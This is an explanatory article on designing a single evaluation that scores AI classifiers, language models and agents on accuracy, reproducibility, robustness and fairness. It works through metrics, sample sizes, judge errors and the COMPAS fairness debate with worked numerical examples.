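# Evaluating an AI system on accuracy, reproducibility, robustness and fairness together

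## The four criteria and how each is measured

Evaluating an AI system means running it on a set of cases and scoring the results against a standard. Accuracy, the most familiar score, is the share of outputs that are correct on a stated set of cases. Reproducibility is the degree to which a result stays the same when someone repeats the run, the training or the evaluation. Robustness is how much of its performance the system keeps when conditions change, such as when a request is reworded or someone deliberately attacks the system. Fairness concerns differences in how the system treats groups of people. All four criteria apply to classifiers, which sort cases into categories (for example, flagging loan applicants as likely to default). They also apply to language models and to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools. A system can score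 well on one criterion and badly on another, and raising one score sometimes lowers another.

Two agents can both score 80% on the same set of tasks but differ in reproducibility. One solves the same 80% of the tasks every time and fails the rest, while the other solves every task four times in five. A company could learn which tasks the first agent fails and give those to a person, but it would have to check all of the second agent's work.

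*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which proposes twelve metrics for agents, measures the difference with outcome consistency. A task with success rate p over repeated runs scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's outcome consistency is the average score over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The steady agent gets 1 and the erratic agent gets (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

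In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) analyze two related measures that are common in agent testing. Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, which equals p^k for a task with success rate p. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. With five attempts, the two agents compare as follows.

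| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| All five attempts succeed (pass^5) | 80% | 33% |
| At least one of five succeeds (pass@5) | 80% | 99.97% |

The evaluator has to compute the last two rows for each task and then average the results across tasks. Raising the overall 80% to the fifth power instead gives 33% for both agents, which is 47 points too low for the steady one.

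Real agents fall between these extremes. *LOGIGEN* (2026), which presents a method for generating agent tasks, reports that a model solved 81.6% of a benchmark's retail tasks on a single run and 56.1% on all four of four runs. The four-run figure would also be 81.6% if the model always solved the same tasks, and 44% if it had the same chance of solving every task on each run. Both patterns appear in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which gave agents three attempts at each analytical task. In one task category, GPT-6 Astra either succeeded on all three attempts or failed on all three, while GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable.

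### Accuracy and calibration

An agent that completes 400 of 500 tasks has an accuracy of 80%, but that figure depends on which 500 tasks were chosen. Milletarì and Kundu give the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% of the time on another. If the first task makes up three quarters of the workload, accuracy is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 35%. If the proportions are reversed, the same agent scores 65%. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore asks evaluators, in the *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* chapter of its risk framework (2023), to pair every accuracy figure with a clearly defined test set that represents the expected conditions of use.

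Accuracy is also a poor guide when one outcome is rare. In the hospital records that *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) used for testing, 11.6% of stays led to readmission within 30 days. A rule that always predicted no readmission would be right 88.4% of the time but would miss every readmission. Two error rates show this problem. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the system wrongly flags, which is 0% here, and the false negative rate is the share of actual positives that it misses, which is 100%.

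Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. To measure it, an evaluator sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. The result is the expected calibration error. Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. It gets 48 of the first group right (80%) and 24 of the second (60%), so the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

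Good calibration does not by itself help anyone find the mistakes. A model with 80% accuracy that attaches "80% sure" to every answer has a calibration error of zero, and its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen success carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. They combine the two in the Brier score, the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the model that always states 80%, the average is 0.16. Compare a model with the same accuracy that states 95% on every answer it gets right and 30% on every answer it gets wrong. Its calibration error is worse, at 0.10, but its average squared error is only 0.02, and a user could catch every mistake by checking the low-confidence answers.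 (Rabanser and colleagues subtract these errors from 1, so that higher is better.)

### Three kinds of reproducibility

**Run-to-run consistency** is whether a system gives the same result when it runs the same case again. Outcome consistency and pass^k both measure it. Setting a language model's temperature to zero removes deliberate randomness from its choice of words, but rounding in floating-point arithmetic and the load on a shared server can still change the output.

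Both measures come out too high if the evaluator uses observed success rates in place of p. A rate estimated from a few runs varies around p, and that variation inflates the square. With five runs per task, the erratic agent's outcome consistency would average about 0.49, although the true value is 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues use this uncorrected form with five runs, so their scores for erratic agents are somewhat too high. The evaluator can remove the excess, on average, by rewriting (2p − 1)² as 1 − 4p(1 − p) and multiplying the p(1 − p) term by K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs.

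Milletarì and Kundu recommend estimating pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed, by counting subsets of runs. If a task succeeds on 8 of 10 runs, then 56 of the 252 possible groups of five runs contain only successes, which gives an estimate of 22%. Raising the 80% success rate to the fifth power gives 33%. Only the subset estimate is right on average over repeated evaluations.

When tasks give partial credit, the evaluator must also decide what score counts as a pass. *Claw-Eval* (2026), an agent benchmark, sets the threshold at 0.75 and tests how other thresholds affect the ranking of models on pass^3. Between 0.70 and 0.80, the ranking stays close to the original, with a rank correlation of at least 0.89. At 0.90, the correlation falls to 0.74.

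Two runs can also reach the same result in different ways. Rabanser and colleagues score how similar an agent's actions and their order are between runs, and how much the cost varies. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measures the point at which two runs of the same task first produce different tokens, the units of text a language model generates.

**Retraining stability** is whether a model retrained by the same procedure makes the same predictions about the same people. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, use a measure called self-consistency from earlier work by Cooper and colleagues. It is the probability that two models, trained by the same procedure on samples of the same size, agree about a given person. If the procedure flags someone as high-risk in 70% of retrainings, two random models agree about that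 person with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The lowest possible value is 0.5, for someone whom half the models flag. Self-consistency is outcome consistency on another scale, since doubling it and subtracting 1 gives (2 × 0.7 − 1)² = 0.16. Low values are a sign of predictive multiplicity, the existence of equally accurate models that disagree about particular individuals.

**Audit reproducibility** is whether another evaluator who repeats the evaluation reaches the same verdict. A simple measure is the share of repetitions that produce the original verdict, reported with the range of scores. If the system originally passed and it passes again in four of five repetitions, the share is 0.8.

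The testing software alone can make a large difference to a model's score. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the language model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The evaluators had used different harnesses, the programs that give the model the questions and grade its answers.

When a score is close to the pass mark, a small change in how a model is run can change the verdict. Zhang and Chu used a language model with 24 billion parameters to classify employment status and compared the rates at which it selected men and women. Under high-precision arithmetic the gap was 0.0567, so the model failed against a tolerance of 0.05. In a compressed format that companies use to cut the cost of serving models, the gap was 0.0417 and the model passed. Zhang and Chu do not conclude that compression made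 the model fairer, because the compressed version selected 54% of people instead of 45% and failed the same test once they held the number of selections equal. At the original thresholds, every verdict that changed in their study had a sampling interval that already contained the pass mark. They propose that auditors declare the acceptable computing configurations in advance and report the range of verdicts across them.

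### Robustness

Robustness is usually measured as accuracy under changed conditions divided by baseline accuracy. An agent that solves 80% of tasks as written and 72% after someone rewords them has a robustness of 0.72/0.80 = 0.90. Rabanser and colleagues compute this ratio for three kinds of change: rewordings, faults in the agent's tools, such as timed-out requests, and format changes in its environment, such as a database returning its fields in a new order. They cap the ratio at 1, so an agent that does better under the new conditions still scores 1.

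A ratio needs to be reported with its baseline, because a weak agent that falls from 50% to 48% scores 0.96 and looks more robust than the one that fell from 80% to 72%, though it solves far fewer tasks under either condition. The ratio also applies only to the changes the evaluator tried. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence. By that standard, a claim that an agent is robust is incomplete if it doesn't list the conditions.

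Robustness to deliberate attacks needs a stricter measure, because an attacker looks for whichever change does the most damage. The evaluator tries many variants of each case and counts the case as a success only if the system gets every variant right. On this measure, run-to-run inconsistency can look like fragility. If the erratic agent is run once on each of five rewordings of a task, it will succeed on all five for only 33% of tasks, even if the wording makes no difference to it. Dividing by its 80% baseline gives a robustness of 0.41. A fair comparison divides instead by the rate at which it succeeds on all five of five runs with the original wording, which is also 33%, so the ratio is 1.

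### Fairness gaps

A fairness gap is the difference in a stated rate between groups. Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 people in each of two groups for a disease. In group A, 500 people have the disease, and the classifier flags 400 of them and 100 of the 500 healthy people. In group B, 200 people have the disease, and the classifier flags 120 of them and 120 of the 800 healthy people.

| Rate | Formula | Group A | Group B | Gap |
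|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct decisions / everyone | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Selection rate | flagged / everyone | 50% | 24% | 26 points |
| False positive rate | healthy and flagged / healthy | 20% | 15% | 5 points |
| False negative rate | ill and missed / ill | 20% | 40% | 20 points |

The classifier is equally accurate for both groups, but it misses ill people in group B twice as often as in group A. Part of the selection-rate gap reflects a difference in base rates. The base rate is the share of a group that actually has the predicted outcome, which is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. When base rates differ, no classifier that does better than guessing can close the last three gaps at once.

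The gap in missed cases deserves attention when a flag leads to treatment, and the gap in false positives when it keeps someone in prison, because those are the errors that do harm. Statistical parity requires equal selection rates. Equalized odds requires both error rates to be equal across groups. Singh and Castillo measure violations of equalized odds as the larger of the two error-rate gaps, which is 20 points in the example. With more than two groups, they subtract the lowest group's rate from the highest. Employment audits often divide selection rates instead of subtracting them. This gives an impact ratio of 24/50 = 0.48 in the example, well below the four-fifths threshold that US practice treats as a warning sign.

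Many language models and agents don't select people, but the same subtraction works on any rate that affects their users. Examples are how often a model correctly answers questions in each of two dialects, and how often it refuses harmless requests, which is called over-refusal.

### Epistemic, operational and normative criteria

Accuracy, calibration and reproducibility are epistemic criteria, which concern whether people can believe the system's outputs and the measurements of it. Robustness is operational, concerning whether the system keeps working well in use, and fairness is normative, concerning whether it treats people acceptably. These classes depend on one another. For example, a fairness gap that a second auditor cannot reproduce is weak evidence of either fairness or unfairness.

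Published frameworks group these criteria differently. NIST puts accuracy and robustness together under "valid and reliable". The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) put accuracy and reproducibility under technical robustness. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) uses eight dimensions and treats the repeatability of the evaluation as a separate layer.

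| Framework | Accuracy | Reproducibility | Robustness | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Valid and reliable | No heading of its own | Valid and reliable | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| European Commission | Technical robustness and safety | Technical robustness and safety | Technical robustness and safety | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| Raza and colleagues | Capability | Robustness (system); separate layer (evaluation) | Robustness; attacks under safety | Fairness |
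| Rabanser and colleagues | Kept apart, as capability | Consistency | Robustness, without attacks | Not covered |

A reader who compares two reports therefore has to check what each heading covers. A "robustness" score under Raza and colleagues' scheme can include repeated runs of an unchanged task but leaves out attacks. The placement of calibration varies even more. Raza and colleagues put the trustworthiness of stated confidence under transparency, while Rabanser and colleagues put it under predictability.

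Some measures fall under two criteria in any classification scheme. If a system is right for 90% of a group of 900 people and 60% of a group of 100, its overall accuracy is 87% and its accuracy for the worst-served group is 60%. The second figure measures both accuracy and fairness. NIST lists false positive and false negative rates among the measures of accuracy, and a difference in either rate between groups is a fairness gap. Retraining stability also bears on fairness, because people can object to how they were treated, as well as to the statistics, if their risk label depends on which of several equally good models the developer happened to keep.

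### The Pareto frontier

When each system has several scores, one system is plainly better than another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of systems that no other system beats in this way. Switching from one of these to any other system can improve one criterion only by worsening another. The example below compares five invented classifiers on accuracy and on the gap in false negative rates.

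| System | Accuracy | False negative gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86% | 12 points | Yes |
| B | 84% | 7 points | Yes |
| C | 82% | 9 points | No: B is better on both |
| D | 80% | 3 points | Yes |
| E | 76% | 3 points | No: D is more accurate with the same gap |

An organization that uses B and wants a smaller gap faces a trade-off, because moving to D lowers both accuracy and the gap by four points. An organization that uses C faces no trade-off, because switching to B improves both. But if it compared C only with D, it would see accuracy fall by two points and the gap by six, and could wrongly conclude that improving fairness requires giving up accuracy.

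Adding criteria tends to put systems back on the frontier. Suppose C has an outcome consistency of 0.75 and the other four lie near 0.60. Then B no longer beats C on every criterion, and choosing between them involves a trade-off. The frontier shows which trade-offs are available but doesn't determine which to accept. NIST makes the same point about trade-off analyses in general, and says that the decision depends on the values at stake in the context.

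A frontier also depends on which systems are compared, and an apparent trade-off can disappear when a better model is added. Singh and Castillo found this with RisCanvi, a risk assessment tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. External audits had found that it missed many people who went on to reoffend and that its false positive rates differed between Spanish nationals and foreigners. Singh and Castillo built a dataset of about 17,500 releases, seventeen times as large as the one behind the current tool, and searched among similarly accurate models for those with the smallest error-rate gaps between groups. These models were more accurate than RisCanvi and had smaller gaps, so RisCanvi had been below the frontier on both criteria.

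## How to design one evaluation that covers all four

Scores on several criteria can show a trade-off only if they all come from the same system. If a developer measures accuracy on one version of a model and fairness on the next, or allows longer reasoning in only one of the tests, the scores come from two different systems. A joint evaluation uses one fixed system and calculates all four scores from a single set of records. Suppose a hospital is considering a language model that reads referral letters and flags the urgent ones.

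### From pass marks to records

The hospital should decide what counts as acceptable before it sees any scores. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (Hollek, Zargham and Kumar, 2026) splits each broad requirement into acceptance criteria that a grader can check against a single response. For a chatbot that advises the public during a measles outbreak, a grader can check whether it asks about vaccination status when that is unknown, whereas "must not increase transmission risk" is too vague to test. The grader marks each criterion as pass, fail or "cannot be determined". Requirements about rates also need a numerical limit, such as the largest acceptable difference between groups in the rate of missed urgent letters.

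Next, the hospital fixes the system's configuration: the model version, provider, prompt, temperature, reasoning effort, any tools and safety filters, and the threshold for flagging a letter. It includes the provider because, as *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns, different companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. That guidance for outside evaluators comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union.

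The hospital will probably adjust the prompt and threshold a few times, and it has to do this on letters left out of the final test. The network's guidance suggests trying ideas on two to five items, tuning on 70–80% and keeping 20–30% for the final evaluation, though it calls these percentages a rule of thumb. A joint evaluation usually needs a larger final set. If the hospital has 5,000 letters and a tenth are urgent, a 20% share contains only 100 urgent letters, which is too few to compare missed cases between groups.

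The final cases should be a random sample of those the model would receive in use, drawn from many sources. Letters from one clinic resemble each other, so another letter from the same clinic adds less information than one from a new clinic. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) applies a correction from survey research called the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per source and ρ is the correlation between results from the same source. With 1,000 letters from 100 clinics and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the letters give about as much precision as 526 independent ones.

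For each letter, the hospital records patient characteristics such as sex, age band and first language. It keeps these labels out of the prompt unless the model will see them when deployed. "Unknown" should be a category of its own, because patients with missing data may differ from the rest.

The hospital then runs every letter once, a random subset several times, and the same subset again with changed wording or conditions. Using the same subset for the repeated and changed runs lets the evaluator separate the effect of a change from run-to-run variation. Much of the data can be used to assess more than one criterion.

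| Data | What it can measure | What it cannot measure |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each original case | Accuracy, calibration, fairness gaps | Run-to-run consistency |
| Repeated runs of the same cases | Consistency, accuracy, the baseline for robustness | Fairness gaps as precisely as the same number of new people |
| Reworded cases or faulty tools | Robustness, overall and for each group | Accuracy in normal use |
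| Deliberate attacks | Robustness to attack | Accuracy or fairness in normal use |
| Extra cases from a small group | Fairness gaps, and accuracy after reweighting | Accuracy as a simple average |
| Several retrained models on the same cases | Retraining stability, and how far accuracy and fairness gaps vary | Run-to-run consistency of one model |
| Cases used for tuning | Nothing in the final report | Any of the four criteria |

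A robustness test can malfunction without any visible sign. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, describe errors in their own tests of two small language models on five safety benchmarks. One test relabeled the answer options, but the scoring program built its prompt from a fixed template that ignored the new labels. On two benchmarks, none of these edits reached the model, and the unchanged scores would have looked like perfect robustness. In another test, the program that extracted answers from the model's text could read only 44% of them and marked the rest wrong. On a benchmark of social bias, the default scoring treated the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer. This is a small case study, but the remedies take little effort: comparing the exact text the model received before and after each change, counting the unreadable answers, and reading a sample of the records.

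### Dividing a fixed number of runs

With a fixed budget, running each case more times means testing fewer cases. If an evaluator runs n cases K times each, the squared standard error of the measured accuracy is b/n + w/(nK). Here b is the variance between cases, which arises because some cases are harder than others, and w is the variance between runs of the same case, which arises because the model doesn't always give the same answer. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls b data noise and w prediction noise. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured and the true value, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction.

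Suppose b = 0.10, w = 0.06 and the hospital can make 5,000 model calls. Running 5,000 letters once each gives a standard error of √(0.16/5,000), or about 0.6 percentage points. Running 1,000 letters five times each gives √(0.10/1,000 + 0.06/5,000), or about 1.1 points.

The first design measures accuracy better but cannot measure consistency. With one run per letter, the evaluator can estimate only the total variance, which is 0.16. Any system with 80% accuracy has that total (0.8 × 0.2), whether it fails on the same letters every time or on different ones. Repeated runs let the evaluator estimate w and calculate outcome consistency as 1 − 4w, which is 0.76 here.

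The evaluator doesn't have to choose between the two extremes. The table compares four ways of spending the 5,000 calls.

| Design | Standard error of accuracy | Standard error of outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 letters once | 0.57 points | No estimate possible |
| 1,000 letters five times | 1.06 points | At most 0.015 |
| 3,750 letters once, 250 others five times | 0.63 points | At most 0.03 |
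| 2,500 letters once, 250 others five times, and five rewordings of those 250 | 0.75 points | At most 0.03 |

The third design measures consistency with almost no loss of precision in the accuracy estimate. The fourth also measures robustness against a proper baseline, and it still estimates accuracy more precisely than the second.

Repeated runs become more useful when the supply of cases is limited. With only 1,000 letters available, going from one run to five lowers the standard error from 1.26 to 1.06 points, but no number of runs can bring it below 1.00. Rewording the cases may be a better use of the extra calls. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ways of using a fixed budget on the general-knowledge test MMLU. Running each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using new questions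 first and then new wordings once the questions ran out.

*AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) similarly recommends at least three rephrasings of each question and advises against repeating any of them. That is sensible for estimating accuracy, but a joint evaluation also needs repeats as a baseline for measuring robustness.

Repeats help most when the evaluator compares two systems on the same cases. Cases that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other, so taking the difference case by case removes much of the between-case variance. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions. If the evaluator treats the results as separate samples, two models with accuracy near 50% must differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable. Pairing the results by question and averaging over many runs reduces this to between two and four points.

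The right standard error also depends on the claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. For a claim about 1,000 particular letters run five times each, the b term drops out and the standard error is 0.35 points. For a claim about future letters, which is what a hospital needs if it wants to use the model on new patients, the standard error is 1.06 points.

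### How many people each group needs

Fairness gaps usually need far more data than overall accuracy. Suppose the model misses 20% of urgent letters in one group and 25% in another. The hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no gap. The number of urgent letters it needs from each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75] / (0.25 − 0.20)² ≈ 1,090.

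The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80% targets. Only urgent letters count toward the miss rate, so if a tenth of letters are urgent, the hospital has to collect about 10,900 letters per group. Detecting the same gap in false positive rates would take only about 1,210 letters per group, because nine tenths of letters are not urgent. Halving the gap roughly quadruples these sample sizes.

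If earlier records show which letters were urgent, the hospital can run the model on the 1,090 urgent letters from each group, which fits within 5,000 calls. It also needs some non-urgent letters, and has to weight the results by how common each kind is before reporting accuracy.

Without such records, the hospital can learn less from 5,000 letters. If one group sends 10% of them, a random sample contains about 50 urgent letters from that group, and the hospital can reliably detect only a gap of about 20 points. Taking 2,500 letters from each group lowers the detectable gap to about 11 points, but it also raises the standard error of overall accuracy, after reweighting, from 0.57 to 0.72 points. Choosing the sample therefore involves a trade-off between measuring accuracy precisely and measuring fairness precisely, even when the model itself involves no trade-off between the two.

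The required sample grows quickly when groups intersect. If a group makes up 10% of patients, its members over 75 may make up only 2% of patients. A random sample would need about 545,000 letters to include 10,900 from that subgroup. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) gives the example of a survey with 6 options for religion, 7 for race, 20 for country of origin and 3 for sexual orientation. These make 2,520 combinations, so an evaluator would need more than 27 million people to have 10,900 in each.

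Small groups often show no significant gap even when one exists. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested an audit procedure on synthetic records of 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases. Error rates differed between age groups by 11 points on average, but the difference was not significant for any disease. The smallest age group in the test data had only about 30 patients with the disease, so the significance test could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more. The smallest group defined by both race and insurance had only 30 patients in total, including those without the disease.

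*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that a group of a few people may not give conclusive evidence of bias, however large the disparity. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports a test that found the same planted gap of 0.15 in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 people and in about 95% when it had 120. The 2026 paper recommends calling an undetected gap in a small group "unresolved" and reporting it with the group's size, the confidence interval and the smallest gap the test could have found. An evaluator can then collect more data or pool related groups, although pooling can hide a gap that affects only one of them.

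### Passing four tests at once

A good system can fail any test by chance, and the risk of at least one failure grows with the number of tests. Suppose a system meets all four standards and has a 90% chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, it has a 0.9⁴, or 66%, chance of passing all four, so about a third of such systems would fail at least one. Raising the overall chance to 90% would require a 97.4% chance of passing each test, which takes more data or more lenient pass marks.

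Tests that share cases are not independent. A sample with unusually hard letters can lower both the accuracy score and the robustness score. If the system has a 90% chance of passing each test, its chance of passing all four can be anywhere from 60%, if the failures never coincide, to 90%, if they always do. To estimate this chance, the evaluator can draw new samples from the existing cases with replacement, recompute the four verdicts each time and count how often the system passes all four. The resampling has to keep all runs and rewordings of a case together. Li and colleagues found that separating them makes the intervals too wide.

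If a system breaches the fairness standard and the fairness test has a 5% chance of missing this, the chance of wrongly approving the system is at most 5%. Requiring it to pass the other three tests as well cannot raise that chance and may lower it. A rule that all four tests must pass therefore protects against bad systems but also rejects some good ones.

The fairness test can itself contain many comparisons. If an evaluator compares 20 independent pairs of groups at the 5% level and no real gaps exist, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Roy and colleagues use a standard correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps an audit flags. This correction makes real gaps in small groups even harder to detect, so the evaluator should choose the most important comparisons in advance.

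### Faulty judges and answer keys

A language model often grades free-text answers, and this judge's mistakes affect every criterion. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones. The measured accuracy is then 0.2 + 0.7 × the true accuracy. The next table shows the effect for the steady agent, which always solves the same 80% of its tasks, assuming the judge's errors vary at random from run to run.

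| Measure | True value | Value according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 76% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.58 |
| Robustness, if rewording lowers accuracy to 72% | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Gap between groups with 80% and 60% accuracy | 20 points | 14 points |

This judge makes the system look less accurate and less consistent than it is, but more robust and fairer. It can also create a gap between groups where none exists. If it accepts 80% of correct answers in one dialect and 90% in another, a system that is 80% accurate in both will appear 8 points less accurate in the first.

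*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses human grades on a sample of the same answers to estimate the judge's two error rates, then corrects the accuracy with them. Here the corrected accuracy is (0.76 − 0.20)/0.70 = 0.80. The human sample can add a lot of uncertainty. With 5,000 judged answers and 200 human-graded ones, the standard error rises from 0.6 to about 3.4 points, nearly all of it from the human-graded sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying one system's correction to another without justification, because the judge may make different errors on each. Its errors may also differ between groups, so a fairness comparison needs human grades from every group.

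Running the same judge again is rarely the best use of money. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), variation between a model's answers was 1.6 to 3.1 times as large as variation between repeated gradings. Changing the judge can matter much more than rerunning it. Messing found that the choice among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in a safety benchmark's average score, while the wording of the judge's prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%.

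Answer keys contain mistakes too. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found that about 10.5% of the labels in a document-classification benchmark were wrong. Correcting them raised measured accuracy, whereas removing duplicate documents and identification codes that gave away the answer lowered it. The combined effect was not the sum of the separate effects, so you can't correct a published score by adjusting for one defect at a time. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reported that average accuracy rose by 7 to 10 points after researchers checked and revised an expert-level exam for language models. When the key is wrong, a model that is confident and right looks badly calibrated, and a model that gives the same right answer every time is scored as perfectly consistent but wrong.

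For fairness, the worst errors in an answer key are those that affect one group more than others. Roy and colleagues cite a widely used health-risk algorithm that gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill White patients because its developers had used health costs as a stand-in for need. An evaluator who checked its predictions against costs would have missed the problem.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts apparent failures into model errors, grader errors and benchmark errors, and counts only model errors against the model. An audit should also check a sample of apparent successes, because a model can score by reproducing a wrong label, and checking only the failures can raise the measured accuracy but never lower it. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) found suspect items with less effort by using a statistical model of how different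 systems answer each item. Mislabeled or subjective items made up 81% of those it flagged and 3% of the others. Land also found that later benchmarks copy such errors from earlier ones, so agreement between two benchmarks doesn't prove that either answer key is right.

### What the report must record

Another evaluator can repeat the work only if the report describes both the system and the test. In its guidance, the International Network asks evaluators to record the model version, provider, code version, prompts, model settings and scoring rules. It also asks them to keep complete logs of the system's answers and the judge's grades, document each change they made while tuning, and report uncertainty with every result. The guidance doesn't cover attack tests or the interpretation of results, and it refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices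 for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents a January 2026 draft that includes a section on analysis and reporting. The report on a joint evaluation needs further entries for each criterion.

| Criterion | What to add to the common record |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Where the cases came from, how many independent sources they represent, and whether the claim covers only these cases or similar ones too |
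| Reproducibility | Runs per case, the results of each run, and which settings changed between repetitions |
| Robustness | Every change tried, proof that it reached the model, and the baseline score |
| Fairness | Group definitions, the number of people and of actual positives in each group, missing labels, and the smallest detectable gap |
| All four together | Pass marks set in advance, the chance that a good system passes everything, and any verdict left undetermined |

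Few published results come close to this. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the run, such as the temperature or the prompt template. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases.

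An evaluator is also unlikely to find a ready-made test. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks and found none that met all six of its criteria for use in government, including realistic tasks and the reporting of cost and fairness. In August 2026, NIST was seeking comments on a draft method for combining several tests into a custom assessment, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

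## Accuracy and fairness

Debates about the "cost of fairness" often treat two questions as one: whether definitions of fairness conflict, and whether making a system fairer makes it less accurate. When base rates differ between groups, it is mathematically impossible for a system that makes mistakes to satisfy all the common definitions at once. Whether fairness reduces accuracy, and by how much, depends on which definition the developer chooses, how good the system already is, and how well the recorded outcomes match the real ones.

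### Conflicts between definitions of fairness

In 2016, journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the label meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of high-risk defendants in each group went on to reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings were correct and that the disparity in errors followed from the property Northpointe defended.

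That property is predictive parity, which requires an equal positive predictive value (PPV) in each group. PPV is the share of positive predictions that are right. To see how it constrains the error rates, take N people with base rate p. The system correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is pN(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N actual negatives gives the false positive rate:

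FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. The table shows this for 1,000 people in each group.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Actual positives | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 60 |
| PPV | 70% | 70% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% |
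| False positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 60/800 = 7.5% |

The developer can only choose which measure will differ between the groups. Raising the second group's false positive rate to 30% while keeping its false negative rate the same would lower its PPV to 37%. If the developer instead lowered the first group's false positive rate to 7.5% while keeping its PPV the same, the system would miss 82.5% of that group's actual positives.

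Chouldechova used COMPAS data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Within two years, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If PPV and false negative rates were equal across the two groups, the formula would give Black defendants a false positive rate 1.6 times that of white defendants. The real disparity was larger because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which raises the last factor in the formula for Black defendants.

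Chouldechova also showed that if a high-risk label adds a fixed amount to a sentence, the average sentences of people who would not reoffend differ between groups by that amount times the gap in false positive rates. With the rates in the table and a 12-month addition, people in the first group who would not reoffend would serve 2.7 months longer on average than such people in the second.

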